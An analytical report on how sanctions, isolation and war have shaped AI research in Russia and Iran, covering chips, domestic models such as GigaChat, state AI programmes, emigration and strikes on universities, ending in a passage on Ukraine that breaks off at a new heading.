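Russia's policy of replacing foreign products, which officials call import substitution, began in 2014, when the first sanctions over Crimea drew attention to how much the state relied on Western products. *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*, from the Russia Program research group, puts foreign products at 64% of Russian software spending at the time and about 90% of IT infrastructure spending.

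### Processors

Right after the invasion, Taiwan's TSMC stopped delivering two lines of Russian-designed processors, MCST's Elbrus, which uses the company's own architecture, and Baikal Electronics' Baikal, which uses ARM. In June 2022 Taiwan banned exports to Russia of processors that run faster than 25 megahertz. Desktop computers passed that speed around 1990, so the ban covers all modern desktop and server processors.

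More than 300,000 finished or half-finished processors stayed in Taiwan, and Baikal Electronics froze production of its server chip. Neither company could easily switch factories, because engineers design a processor for one factory's process and have to redesign almost all of it for another. The government considered two Chinese manufacturers, SMIC and Hua Hong, but The Russia Program reports that they were unwilling because they feared secondary sanctions, which Washington imposes on foreigners who deal with sanctioned Russians.

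Russia's own chip factories are generations behind. Huxiu's *消失的大国* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that Mikron, the main Russian chipmaker, can reliably produce chips only at 180 to 90 nanometres. Smaller numbers mean newer generations, which fit more transistors in the same area. Russia plans to reach 65 and then 28 nanometres between 2027 and 2030. TSMC made Nvidia's A100 at 7 nanometres and was already selling 28-nanometre chips in 2011, so even if Russia meets its target, it will reach 28 nanometres almost two decades after TSMC.

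Saving the Elbrus and Baikal processors would have done little for AI research. Both are general-purpose chips that run a server's operating system and assign its work, while GPUs do nearly all the calculation in training AI models. Russia had no domestic rival to Nvidia's training chips even before the war.

### The registry of domestic software

Software looked easier to replace. A 2015 law created an official registry of Russian software, and from early 2016 state bodies generally had to buy a listed product if a suitable one existed. The main conditions for listing were that the product's owner be Russian, with no more than 50% foreign ownership, and pay no more than 30% of its revenue abroad in licence fees.

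The conditions for registering software as Russian covered who owned the product and who got paid, but not who had written the code. Because open-source code carries no licence fee, a Moscow company could take a free foreign program, change the name and the menus, and register the result as Russian.

From 2021 the exemption from value-added tax on software licences covered only registered products. The Russia Program says that registrations jumped as a result, but that companies were rearranging their legal structures rather than writing new code.

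State agencies were already barred from buying foreign software when a presidential decree in March 2022 extended the ban to private companies in critical sectors such as banking, energy and health care. Many of these companies had nothing to switch to. A 2024 study by K2 Cyber Security, which The Russia Program cites, found that for 30% of companies import substitution had in effect meant replacing Western software with Chinese software.

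The government has since tightened the rules. A July 2025 law set up three registries to separate genuinely domestic products from those that only met the formal conditions, and in 2026 the ministry added tests for AI software and for compatibility with Russian operating systems. The Russia Program thinks this closes the loophole after ten years, although only a small fraction of listed programs work with Russian operating systems.

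The registry affects AI researchers less than it affects banks, since most of the researchers' tools are already open-source. But anyone building a Russian language model faces the same choice between developing it from scratch and adapting a free foreign one.

### Three ways to make a Russian model

A developer who trains a model from scratch starts with parameters set to random numbers. The model processes trillions of words, and after each batch the training software adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the next word a little better. This stage, called pretraining, takes most of the computing power. It produces a "base model", which has learned languages, facts and code but does not reliably follow instructions.

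Continued pretraining trains someone else's base model further on new text, such as Russian books and websites. The model keeps most of what it has already learned, so this takes far less text and computing than training one from scratch.

Fine-tuning is even cheaper. The developer trains the model further on examples of requests with good answers, which changes its behavior more than its knowledge. A bank can fine-tune a model to follow its loan rules, but it can't make the model good at Russian this way if the original was poor at it.

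T-Bank, one of Russia's largest private banks, chose continued pretraining. Its T-lite and T-pro models of late 2024 start from Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, and add training on Russian web pages, books, code and the bank's own data. T-pro 2.0 starts from Qwen 3. The bank says building on existing models costs up to 90% less than training from scratch.

T-lite-0.1, an early version, started from Llama 3.1 8B, a model by the American company Meta, according to *GigaChat*, a page by Sber's developers on the Russian code-sharing site GitVerse. Sber's developers tested both models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects. The extra training raised the score slightly on a Russian version of the exam, from 54.1 to 55.5, but lowered it on the English one, from 65.2 to 62.6.

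Sber trains its GigaChat models from scratch. In November 2025 it announced two such models, whose weights anyone may use commercially (Business Report, 2025). Sber's developers, who publish as ai-sage, describe the larger one in *GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview (702B-A36B)* as "inspired by DeepSeek V3", a Chinese model, but trained on their own collection of text. They borrowed DeepSeek's general design, in which only about a twentieth of the model's parameters process any one word, but not its weights.

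The Russia Program argues that Russian companies lack the chips to train large models from scratch, and that prominent models from Yandex and Sber are "reportedly" Chinese ones with extra training. The claim about Chinese models is almost certainly wrong for Sber. ai-sage's *GigaChat 3.5*, a list of downloads from July 2026, includes the base model and checkpoints (copies saved during training), so anyone can compare them with a Chinese model. GigaChat 3.5 has 432 billion parameters, while the two DeepSeek models that Sber compares it with have 685 billion and 284 billion, and a developer can't simply load one model's weights into another of a different size.

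Chinese models may still have influenced GigaChat through its training text. According to Sber's model card on Hugging Face, the training data for *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra* included about 5.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of synthetic text, which AI models write. The card does not name those models, so it is unclear whether any were Chinese.

It is harder to tell whether YandexGPT starts from Chinese weights. Other developers have been able to test a small Yandex model, YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B, but a company can train a small model itself and still start its larger ones from Chinese weights, because the 90% saving is worth having on those. The Russia Program's claim may well be right about some of Yandex's larger models.

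Sber's model cards suggest that it has used newer Nvidia chips than the A100s in its best-known supercomputer. The developers trained GigaChat 3.5 entirely in FP8, a compact number format that A100s can't calculate in. The first Nvidia chip that could was the H100, and Sber tested the speed of a small GigaChat on one, according to ai-sage's *GigaChat3.1 10B A1.8B*. Sber could not buy H100s from Nvidia, so it probably obtained some through intermediaries or rented them abroad. AsiaOne's report that Russia built its training supercomputers before the war is therefore probably true only of the machines Russia has made public.

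### How good are they?

Nearly all of the available scores come from Sber, which chose the tests and the rival models. The Hugging Face model card for *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* is the most useful source because it includes tests on which Sber's model did worse than its rival. It compares the July 2026 model with DeepSeek V3.2, from late 2025.

| Test | What it measures | GigaChat 3.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
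|---|---|---|---|
| MERA Text | A range of tasks in Russian | 67.3 | 61.7 |
| Ru LLM Arena | Answers to Russian prompts, scored against GPT-5's | 62.9 | 63.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | Hard exam questions in English | 75.7 | 81.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 42.6 | 44.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Long tasks at a computer's command line | 13.5 | 29.2 |
| Average of all 15 tests | | 60.1 | 61.0 |

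In Sber's comparison, GigaChat roughly equals an older DeepSeek model in Russian but trails it in most other areas, and by a wide margin in long independent work on a computer. AI agents need that skill, and it matters most if AI is to do research. The comparison also makes GigaChat look more competitive with Chinese models than it was, because DeepSeek had already released its V4 generation. Sber left V4 out of this table but included a V4 model in a separate table of base models on the same model card.

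In October 2026 Dmitry Solntsev, who runs Sber's Siberian division, said that GigaChat was about a month behind the latest DeepSeek, down from a year at the start (WEK's *GigaChat отстаёт от DeepSeek всего на месяц заявил президент Сибирского банка Сбербанка* (2026)). The version available then, GigaChat 3.5, was slightly behind a DeepSeek model more than half a year older, by Sber's own scores. Solntsev may have been thinking of the next version.

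Sber released GigaChat 4 on 26 November with a smaller version, GigaChat 4 37B, according to Vedomosti's *«Сбер» представил новые модели GigaChat и Kandinsky* (2026). *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives* (2026), a publicity text on ITWeb, describes a model that can work alone for several hours and complete more than a hundred steps. Sber reports that GigaChat 4 scored 86 points in Russian dialogue, against 82 for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, and tied for first place in general tasks with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 87. It reports 85 points in programming but gives no rival's score. It also reports a 15-point gain over the previous version in agent work, which was the weak spot in July. That would be a large improvement if outside testers confirm it.

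Sber's rivals in this comparison were four Chinese models and one from the French company Mistral, with no American models. A tie with Chinese models would still leave GigaChat 4 some months behind the American leaders. Russian models did much worse in a December 2025 ranking, apparently of answers in Russian, where the best of them came 25th, but Sber has replaced its flagship at least twice since.

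In Sber's own tests, small Russian models trailed a Chinese one. FriendliAI's *GigaChat3.1 10B A1.8B*, a copy of another Sber model card, lists average scores on two comparisons of chatbot answers. A small GigaChat scored 51.2, YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B scored 14.1, and a Chinese Qwen model with four billion parameters scored 58.8. The Yandex model is probably the oldest of the three, so its score shouldn't count for much.

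### What the AI law counts as Russian

Russia's first federal AI law took effect on 1 September 2026. It covers models with at least one billion parameters, and Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here's what it's really selling*, from an American think tank, explains its two privileged categories:

- A **sovereign** model must stay under a Russian developer's control for its whole life, and the developer must be able to reproduce it in full.
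- A **national** model may contain foreign components under open licences, provided the Russian developer controls them.

Stricter rules on which models qualify take effect in March 2027. GigaChat looks like the natural candidate for "sovereign", although an inspector could reasonably question whether it is fully reproducible, since it was trained on trillions of words generated by unnamed models. T-pro, which is built on a Chinese model, could be "national" at best. The "national" category in effect gives official approval to models like T-pro, which the software registry used to admit by accident.

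As the Atlantic Council describes them, the criteria for a sovereign model cover who controls it and where it runs but not who made the chips, so a model that Sber trained on Nvidia GPUs can qualify.

Both kinds of model must generate their answers and store their data in Russian-owned data centres inside Russia. This requirement is hard to reconcile with Putin's recent decree on using data centres abroad. A model that generated its answers in Kazakhstan would presumably lose its status.

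Both must also pass a state check that they obey Russian law and respect "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". The status could be worth a good deal of money. *The Kremlin*, from the Indian think tank Gateway House, describes a further "trusted" classification in the bill parliament passed in July. Models that pass a security review get this classification and preference in state purchasing.

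Developers may well censor more than the law demands to be sure of passing. The Atlantic Council cites a 2025 study in which GigaChat and YandexGPT often refused to answer political questions. iva, a user of the online forum LessWrong, found milder censorship in an informal test of GigaChat 3. Asked 21 questions in Russian on topics sensitive in Russia, the model refused three and gave pro-Russian answers to three. Qwen slanted its answers to 19 of 21 comparable questions towards the Chinese Communist Party. GigaChat may have refused less often than in the 2025 study because iva ran the downloaded model, without any filters Sber adds to its chatbot. One AI model wrote the questions and graded the answers, so the exact counts are unreliable, but grading errors are unlikely to explain a gap of 19 to 3.

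### A working industry?

Gateway House argues that Russia built "a functioning, sovereign AI ecosystem" of language models, medical software and state funding, despite the departure of Western firms and sanctions that should have destroyed the sector. Kiselev (2026) argues the opposite in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, and calls GigaChat a niche product for the domestic market, particularly the state.

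Russians use a lot of domestic AI. Huxiu cites a ranking by the American investment firm a16z in which Yandex's browser, which includes its Alice AI assistant, has 71 million monthly users and places in the world's top ten on mobile. Some of those people only want a browser, but the assistant is still more than a niche product. Companies' use of rented GPUs rose by 507% in a year, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race* (2026).

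The size of the industry is much less certain. Gateway House values Russia's AI market in 2025 at $6.3 billion, whereas bne IntelliNews puts the AI software market at 25 billion roubles ($318 million), a twentieth as much. The larger figure must include much more than software. Gateway House also reports that more than 52% of large Russian organisations are adopting AI, but its source is Sber, which sells AI to such organisations.

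The cost of Sber's new model also suggests how little the market can support. Experts told Vedomosti that the model, which the newspaper called Russia's largest, had cost 4 to 6 billion roubles to develop. That is 16% to 24% of what the country spent on AI software in 2025, for a model that Sber then gave away. A state-controlled bank can afford this for reasons of prestige or policy, but a start-up that had to earn the money back could not.

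Kiselev blames institutions more than sanctions. Entrepreneurs who can't rely on courts or property rights build their companies elsewhere, as the founders of Nebius did. He quotes the historian Loren Graham, who told a St Petersburg audience in 2016 that Russia was good at inventing technology and bad at selling it. This is a good explanation of why no Russian OpenAI has appeared, and the war can't be the whole cause, since Graham made the point six years before the invasion. It explains less about research, which by Graham's account Russia did well.

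### Dependence on China

The Russia Program's main thesis is that Moscow is becoming "less dependent on Washington and more dependent on Beijing". Russian developers build on Chinese models because they are free and good.

Russia still relies on American chip designs, but now needs Chinese and Hong Kong traders to get them, which leaves it dependent on both the United States and China. In a survey of Russian companies reported by bne IntelliNews, the most common GPU was the Nvidia A4000, an American workstation card. Chinese factories won't make Russian processors, and Sber's talks on buying Chinese AI chips were inconclusive in May.

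Beijing could not switch off the copy of Qwen on T-Bank's own servers the way American companies switched off their services in 2022. The Russia Program makes this point when it urges Washington to release more open American models, though the point weakens the group's own thesis. T-Bank also changed from Meta's model to Alibaba's within its first few releases, so the supplier of a base model seems fairly easy to replace.

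Beijing could still do gradual harm. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, T-Bank would keep the ones it had but fall further behind with each new generation. It might then turn to GigaChat, whose weights are free and whose maker is in Moscow, or to an American or French open model. Political influence would be harder to notice. A model built on Qwen may keep some of Qwen's political slant, which hardly matters for questions about mortgages but matters more if a ministry uses the model to summarise news about Taiwan.

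### Products and research

Adapting Qwen for a bank gives Russia a product but adds little to its research capacity. Very few Russian organisations still develop new methods for large language models.

Sber develops its own language models, called GigaChat. *GigaChat Family* (2025) describes experiments in training them and a new way of cutting Russian text into tokens. Ordinary attention, the mechanism by which a model looks back at earlier words, needs more memory as the text gets longer. In GigaChat 3.5, Sber replaced some of the attention layers with "linear attention", which keeps a running summary of fixed size. By Sber's figures, the model needs about a quarter as much memory per word as its predecessor and has 40% fewer parameters. Such savings are especially useful to a laboratory that can't freely buy chips.

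Mixing the two kinds of layer can make training unstable, so the developers paired each such change with a stabilising one. One stabilising change multiplies the signal inside the network by an adjustable gate. A standard gate starts at about 0.5, which would halve the signal at the start of training, so they doubled the gate's value to start near 1 and let it be lowered where needed during training.

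This is competent, useful engineering research, but most of the components came from abroad, including DeepSeek's version of attention. Sber also published the base model and checkpoints, which lets university groups study how a large model develops during training, if they can get the hardware. Sber's example for running the finished model uses eight GPUs.

T-Bank's choice makes more sense for almost any other Russian company. A research director who can get a decent Russian-speaking model for a tenth of the price will struggle to justify paying the full amount, and each company that chooses the cheaper option has less need for people who can train a model from scratch. Yandex may already have made the same choice for its larger models, which would leave Sber as the only Russian company known to train a large language model from scratch.

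## What have long isolation and the 2026 war done to AI research in Iran?

Iran has been under American sanctions since 1979, with a partial easing between 2016 and 2018, so some scientists have spent their entire careers under them. Its universities publish many AI papers and train engineers whom foreign laboratories want to hire, but no Iranian organisation has built a model that competes with the leading American or Chinese ones. In April 2026 an air strike wrecked the computing centre of Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, the country's best-known engineering school.

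### Many papers, no leading model

Hossein Afshin, the vice president for science and technology, said in June 2026 that Iran ranked between 12th and 14th in the world in "AI knowledge creation", according to *Iran ranks among world’s top 14 nations in AI knowledge creation* (2026) by Press TV, the Iranian state's English-language broadcaster. Afshin does not seem to have named the ranking, but it is probably a count of papers.

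Iran plausibly ranks high by number of AI papers. The Russian NTI centre, which had no reason to exaggerate Iran's output, counted about 5,500 Iranian AI journal papers in 2020, roughly five times Russia's total.

Iran does less well on more selective measures. Afshin said in August 2025 that Iran had risen from 33rd to 30th in the Nature Index, as Iran Daily reported in *Iran to launch national GPU farm for AI training by late September*. The index counts papers in a limited set of prestigious science journals and mostly leaves out AI conferences, so it measures Iranian science in general. Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, which compares 36 countries on their AI activity, does not include Iran, as the American security company Recorded Future notes in *Iran’s AI Ambitions* (2025).

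Much of the gap between papers and models is due to hardware. A researcher with one good graphics card can propose a new way to classify medical images and publish the result, but a leading language model takes thousands of GPUs. Afshin conceded that a lack of computing power had long been one of the main obstacles to turning Iranian science into products, according to Message of Wisdom's *Iran ranks among world’s top 14 countries in AI knowledge creation* (2026), a blog's copy of a news report. In The National (2025), an Abu Dhabi newspaper, the industrial AI expert Alireza Karami called Iranian models "impressive but small in scale" and said that developers ended up relying on smuggled chips.

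Iranian researchers are less cut off from foreign colleagues than from foreign chips. The United States is their most frequent partner, and the number of joint papers rose from 2,051 in 2015 to 5,153 in 2024, according to the Hoover Institution's *Iran's S&T Ecosystem* (2025), a guide for American research-security staff. The guide describes this as an increase of more than 250%, but it is about 150%. Most of that period came after Washington restored its sanctions in 2018. Many of the American co-authors are probably Iranian emigrants, who would have the contacts and the motive to keep working with people in Iran.

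### Who leaves, and why

Iran loses researchers more steadily than Russia, which lost them in a sudden wave, and it loses them earlier in life. The best graduates of Sharif or the University of Tehran often leave for a doctorate abroad. Affiliation data would miss many of them, because someone who emigrates at 23 has usually published nothing from Iran. A net migration rate like the one Lovakov calculated for Russia would therefore understate Iran's loss.

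Maryam Mirzakhani, a Sharif graduate and the first woman to win the Fields Medal in mathematics, earned her doctorate at Harvard and was a professor at Stanford when she won. In AI, Azalia Mirhoseini and Mohammad Norouzi both studied at Sharif before joining Google's research laboratories, where Mirhoseini used AI to design chips and Norouzi worked on image generation. US government surveys have long shown that most Iranians who earn an American doctorate stay in the United States, at rates among the highest of any nationality.

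Fewer Iranians now reach American universities. According to the Hoover guide, the United States had 54,340 Iranian students in 1978, probably more than from any other country, and 12,430 by 2024. The United States closed its Tehran embassy after the 1979 hostage-taking, so applicants have to travel to a third country for a visa, and some now study in Canada or Europe instead. The fall in numbers therefore does not mean that fewer people want to go. *The Quiet Loss of Iranian Scientific Talent in US Labs*, by Goodarzi, an Iranian scientist in the United States, describes how a 2026 freeze on American visa applications from 39 countries closed the route almost completely.

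Researchers leave Iran for many reasons that are hard to rank. An appeal by scientists, excerpted in Briefly's *Calling all scientists*, mentions low pay, inflation, oppression, sanctions, power cuts, poor internet connections and the difficulty of getting visas for conferences. The Hoover guide stresses jobs, because only half of Iranian graduates are employed. Some of the other half are not looking for work, but job prospects are still poor enough to give graduates with offers abroad a reason to leave.

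Applicants for academic posts at civilian universities also go through interviews and background checks on their loyalty to the state's ideology. Iran bans members of the Baha'i faith from higher education.

Afshin told reporters in August 2025 that people would stay once they felt they could get all the training they needed at home, and he announced free AI courses for about two million students. The courses are unlikely to persuade the people Iran most needs to keep, who already have excellent training and are sought by foreign universities because of it. More courses also won't raise professors' salaries or make GPUs easier to import.

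UNESCO, the UN's science and education agency, warned that the 2026 war could make emigration worse, the news site SciDev.Net reported in *Iran war hits ‘centres of hope’, halts science research* (2026). Any wave of emigration that began in the spring of 2026 would hardly show up in publication records before 2027.

### The state's AI programme

In November 2021 Ali Khamenei, then Supreme Leader, said Iran should become one of the world's top ten countries in AI. Officials turned this into a roadmap for 2032 with ambitious targets, including $8 billion of investment, 600,000 trained experts and 12% of GDP coming from AI.

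Iran took almost three years to create a body to run the programme. President Ebrahim Raisi ordered a national AI centre in December 2023, and the National AI Organization opened in July 2024, after his death. The Supreme Council of the Cultural Revolution, which polices the ideology of Iranian education, had to approve it first. The council checked the organisation's statutes and 18,000 supporting documents for Western influence, according to Recorded Future. By March 2025 the semi-official news agency Tasnim suggested that the government might dissolve the organisation.

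Money was also short. In early 2025 the National Development Fund, a state fund, set aside $115.6 million for AI, as bne IntelliNews' *Iran launches AI bid to close massive tech gap* reports. Only $15.6 million of that was grants to universities and private research centres, and the rest was project loans. A university group working on a new training method, unlike a company with customers, usually can't repay a loan. Recorded Future puts the comparable budgets at about $1.2 billion for the United Arab Emirates and $2 billion for Saudi Arabia.

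Inflation then reduced the value of budgets set in rials. The government allocated 50 trillion rials to AI for the year from March 2024, which the Tehran Times converted to about $100 million. At the rate implied by Iranian internet prices in May 2026, about 1.7 million rials to the dollar, the same sum would buy about $30 million of imported hardware. Iran has several exchange rates, and the first conversion may have used an official one, so the real loss is probably somewhat smaller.

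#### The GPU farm

Officials promised a national "GPU farm", a data centre full of AI chips, several times:

- In February 2025 an assistant to Afshin announced three farms, according to ANA's *Iran to Launch 3 GPU Farms to Develop AI* (2025). The first was to open at a university in May.
- In March 2025 Afshin credited an existing GPU farm with making the national AI platform possible, according to CISTC's *Iran embarks on AI development with national open-source platform*, a page from the vice presidency's office for international cooperation.
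- In August 2025 Afshin said that the equipment had arrived and that all the GPUs would be running by late September. ANA gave the date as early October.

Officials do not seem to have announced a full opening after that. In June 2026 Afshin spoke of a major investment in processing capacity, without mentioning a farm. Some of the chips were certainly in use before then, since CISTC reports that 12 universities and nearly 20 companies had connected to the platform. The state most likely bought a modest number of GPUs and brought them into use gradually, while officials kept announcing the finished farm.

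Universities also have their own machines. Amirkabir University of Technology's *The High Performance Computing Research Center (HPCRC)* describes a centre in Tehran, founded in 2001, that rents out GPUs and develops language models. A few GPU servers are enough to adapt an existing model, but training a large one takes hundreds.

#### The platform and Persian models

The government unveiled a prototype of its AI platform in March 2025, with Sharif as its main partner. The designers meant it to keep working when Iran's internet connection failed, according to *Iran unveils national AI platform prototype* (2025) by Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster in London that opposes the government. Afshin planned a test version for September 2025 and a final release for March 2026. He also promised an open-source large language model for Persian to reduce dependence on foreign models.

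So far, well-known Persian models have been built on foreign ones, as T-Bank's Russian models were. In 2024, the Tehran company Part released Dorna, built on Meta's Llama 3, and the University of Tehran released PersianMind, built on Llama 2.

The case for building a Persian model in Iran is also getting weaker, because foreign models now handle Persian better. A local model still has advantages when foreign companies block Iranian users or the government cuts the internet connection, but Iran can get those advantages by running a usable existing model itself.

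The state's priorities also add little to Iran's AI research capacity. Recorded Future found that the country had used AI mainly for cyberattacks, propaganda, weapons and the surveillance of its own citizens. Most of these uses need only competent engineers working with existing models.

### The strikes on universities

The war began on 28 February 2026. In the early hours of 6 April, an air strike hit the Information and Communication Technology Center at Sharif University of Technology. The university's president, Massoud Tajrishy, wrote in an open letter that the strike had destroyed servers and research data gathered over decades (Sharif University of Technology, 2026). Mohammed Vesal, an economics professor there, told the Associated Press the same day that all the university's web services were down (Arab Times, *Airstrike Hits Tehran’s Sharif University, Disrupts Online Systems*, 2026).

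In *How Iran's universities became a target of US-Israeli attacks*, an article for the website Middle East Eye, Hearst (2026) reports that the damaged buildings housed an AI centre whose staff had spent two years training models in Persian. Nobody died in the strike, but a student who worked at the centre told her that most of its equipment was gone.

It is unclear how much of the state's AI hardware was in those buildings. Officials had said the first GPU farm would be at a university, and Sharif was building the platform, so some of its chips may well have been there. Ten weeks later, Afshin praised the country's improved AI infrastructure, but his published remarks did not mention the strike.

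Estimates of the wider damage differ, partly because they count different things. The science ministry said during the war that strikes had hit at least 30 universities. The British Society for Middle Eastern Studies counted at least 16 damaged universities and research centres. On 1 July a ministry official gave a final tally of 44 damaged centres and losses of 33 trillion tomans, "about $1.9 billion", according to Press TV's *US-Israeli attacks damage 44 Iranian scientific centers* (2026).

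These are the government's own figures, and the dollar amount is probably ten times too high. A toman is ten rials, so 33 trillion tomans is 330 trillion rials, or roughly $200 million at about 1.7 million rials to the dollar. Somebody may have confused the two units, which is easy to do, or the dollar figure may be right and the toman figure may be missing a digit.

#### Deaths

An Iranian official said that the attacks on universities had killed at least 60 students and 10 professors, according to *Iran Confirms at Least 60 University Students and 10 Professors Killed* (2026) from Common Dreams, a left-wing American news site. No one has published a breakdown by field, so it is unknown how many of them were AI researchers.

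A few of those killed worked or studied in fields close to AI. Iran's state news agency IRNA reported that Saeed Shamghadri, an associate professor of electrical engineering, died with his family in an air strike on 22 March. In the shorter war of June 2025, Israeli strikes killed Yasmin Bakouei, a master's student in computer engineering at Sharif, and her family, according to Times Higher Education's *Israel’s strikes have sent shockwaves through Iran’s academic community*.

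The deaths are few compared with Iran's 3.5 million students or any ordinary year's emigration, but their effect on those who remain could be larger. Kaveh Madani, an Iranian scientist, told SciDev.Net that the worst damage was to the ambition of young people who are supposed to be planning a career.

#### Military targets?

Israel's military said it had struck military infrastructure at some university sites, including Imam Hossein University in Tehran, which belongs to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. It alleged that the sites were used to develop weapons, according to Egypt Independent. Hearst argues that the places hit had no military connections and had only scientific research in common.

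That goes too far, since by her own account Isfahan University of Technology, which was hit twice, produced the national radar project and designed Iran's first submarine. The Hoover guide says civilian universities often take on defence work as part of ordinary research, and cites a drone project at Sharif with co-authors in the United States, Britain and Australia. None of this shows that Sharif's AI centre did military work, and the student who spoke to Hearst said it did not. In *As Iran shows, dual-use research risks making campuses military targets*, Ramezani (2026) discusses how research with both civilian and military uses can put a whole campus at risk.

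Some work has resumed. In November 2026, Sharif University opened a centre for AI in energy to cut industrial waste and bring the university closer to companies, according to Press TV's *Sharif University launches energy AI center to boost industrial efficiency* (2026). Such applied work is the easiest to restart with little hardware.

### The internet shutdowns

Iran's government caused some of the wartime damage itself by restricting internet access. It cut the country off from the international internet for about a week during the June 2025 war, and restricted access again in 2026, first during the January protests and then from the start of that year's war. The wartime disruption was in its 13th week by 25 May, according to Iran International's *Iran’s internet curbs choke AI startup opportunities* (2026), which summarises a report in the reformist Tehran newspaper Shargh.

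Shargh reported that developers at small Iranian software companies could no longer reach AI tools reliably. These tools had made it possible to start a business with little more than a laptop, and coding assistants had made programmers up to 50% faster. The state sold better connections, known as "internet pro", to selected users. A large data package cost more than 20 million rials, about $12, in a country where the minimum wage is just over $90 a month.

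Shargh put the direct losses at more than 3,000 trillion rials over 60 days. Iran International converted this to about $4 billion, which is probably too high. The same article estimates daily losses of $30 million to $40 million for internet-dependent businesses, or $1.8 billion to $2.4 billion over 60 days. Converting the rial figure at the rate used for the $12 data package also gives about $1.8 billion.

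The effect on university research was more uneven. Asadollah Hosseini-Chegeni, an agricultural researcher at Lorestan University, told SciDev.Net that scientists could still reach international resources through university networks, though with technical problems that predated the war. Students at home fared worse, because universities had moved their teaching online just as the government restricted the internet.

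The loss is probably greater for AI research than for agriculture. A machine-learning group needs to download models and datasets of many gigabytes, sync code with collaborators abroad, and read papers that are only weeks old. A researcher who can open a journal article but can't download a new open-weight model has lost most of what made sanctions bearable.

The state's hackers seem to have fared better. According to Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026), a group probably tied to the intelligence ministry used ChatGPT to prepare an attack on an American vehicle-tracking company in April 2026, six weeks into the shutdown. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in Iran, so neither the American exclusion nor the Iranian shutdown stopped the users Washington worried about most.

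### Sanctions, state control or war?

Iran had no leading models before the war began, so the war cannot explain their absence. Ebrahimi, an Iranian conservation researcher, made a similar point in Mongabay's *War reveals the isolation of Iran's scientists* (2026), saying that the war made the scientists' isolation easier to see but did not cause it. The effects of sanctions and state control are harder to separate because both have lasted for more than forty years, but it helps to ask who could reverse each loss.

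| Loss | Main cause | Who could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| No legal supply of advanced GPUs | Export controls and sanctions | Washington |
| No foreign cloud accounts or bank payments | Sanctions and over-compliance | Washington, banks and technology companies |
| Loyalty checks on staff, ban on Baha'is | State control | Tehran |
| Internet shutdowns | State control, in response to protest and war | Tehran |
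| Wrecked servers and laboratories | War | Tehran, slowly and at high prices because of sanctions |
| Lost research data | War | Nobody, where no copy survives |
| Steady emigration | Pay, politics and access together | Tehran and Washington, each in part |

Dates help somewhat to separate the effects of sanctions from those of state control. A 2022 UN report that Recorded Future cites found that investors' appetite for Iranian technology start-ups fell sharply after 2018, when American sanctions returned. State control first did great damage more than a decade before the comprehensive American embargo of 1995. The new Islamic government closed the universities in June 1980, and when they reopened in 1983 it had expelled the students and professors who opposed its rulings.

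#### The case that sanctions bred self-reliance

Elizabeth Heyes, writing for the think tank ORF Middle East, argues that isolation has been less effective than Washington intended. Iran built a large drone industry and a capable force of hackers despite sanctions. It buys foreign parts through intermediaries, using oil revenue and cryptocurrency. A UN Development Programme analysis she cites suggests that Iranian start-ups also benefited from having no foreign competitors at home.

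Iran's drones are evidence of technical ability, but they are poor evidence about its AI research. A Shahed drone costs between $20,000 and $50,000 and uses parts that can be smuggled in a few boxes at a time, which is not a practical way to assemble a large training cluster. The absence of foreign competitors helped companies sell to Iranians, but they could do that without inventing anything.

Iran has also become self-reliant in the fields the state chose to fund. According to the Hoover guide, Iran turned to developing its own weapons during the war with Iraq in the 1980s, and its other sciences have not kept pace. A twenty-year plan adopted in 2005 aimed to make Iran the region's leader in science, technology and the economy by 2025. Iran missed those targets, which the guide attributes to sanctions, state mismanagement and tension over the nuclear programme.

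#### The case that repression did more harm

By contrast, Index on Censorship's *Science in Iran* (2024) describes a government that intimidates and oppresses its scientists. Institutional rankings are consistent with this description. Recorded Future notes that Iran ranked 64th overall in the Global Innovation Index, a yearly comparison of countries, but 127th for its institutions and 131st for its regulation. Iran's people and research raise its overall rank despite the poor conditions in which they work, which lower it. Sanctions probably reduce some of these scores too, because they make any business environment worse.

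In a 2025 report, Recorded Future blames both isolation and state control, without ranking them. Which did more harm probably depends on whether one looks at chips or people. Sanctions are the bigger obstacle to training a leading model, since even a free and well-run Iran could not buy 10,000 Nvidia chips under export controls. Repression probably did more damage to the research workforce, because it drove out or excluded researchers whom no US sanctions licence could have kept. People take longer to replace than chips, so repression may have harmed Iranian science more over forty years, though nobody has measured this.

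Reza Majdzadeh and Mohammad Reza Farzanegan argue in a letter to *Science*, summarised in Marburg University's *New letter in Science* (2026), that the causes also make each other worse. Madani told SciDev.Net that replacing bombed equipment under sanctions is very costly and sometimes impossible. In Banks's *Researchers express ‘grave concern’ over attacks on Iranian institutions and science* (2026), Alireza Qaiumzadeh, a physicist in Norway who organised an open letter against the strikes, said that his colleagues had built many of the destroyed institutions over decades under sanctions.

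Sharif's lost data shows how isolation left research exposed to the war. As a state university, Sharif could hardly have used an American cloud company to keep a copy abroad, as Ukraine did with its critical data. Iran's own policy also favoured domestic platforms that would keep working during a shutdown, and these need servers inside the country, where bombs could reach them.

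## What do Ukraine and other affected states add?

Ukraine helps to show how much of Russia's loss of AI research capacity came from isolation. Until October 2026, Russia's laboratories had lost many of their foreign suppliers but hardly any of their buildings. In Ukraine, Russian attacks had damaged or destroyed 74 of roughly 300 universities by July 2023. But no sanctions stop Ukrainian researchers from buying foreign chips, renting cloud computing or working with colleagues abroad, and many foreign universities offered them posts.

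The comparison is imperfect because Ukrainian science had been shrinking for decades before 2022. The country had 313,079 scholars in 1990 and 82,032 in 2012, according to *Implications of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine for the international mobility* (Hladchenko, 2025). Some had emigrated and others had found better-paid work outside science. The losses since 2022 are much smaller, but they came from an already depleted system.

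### Counting the scientists who left

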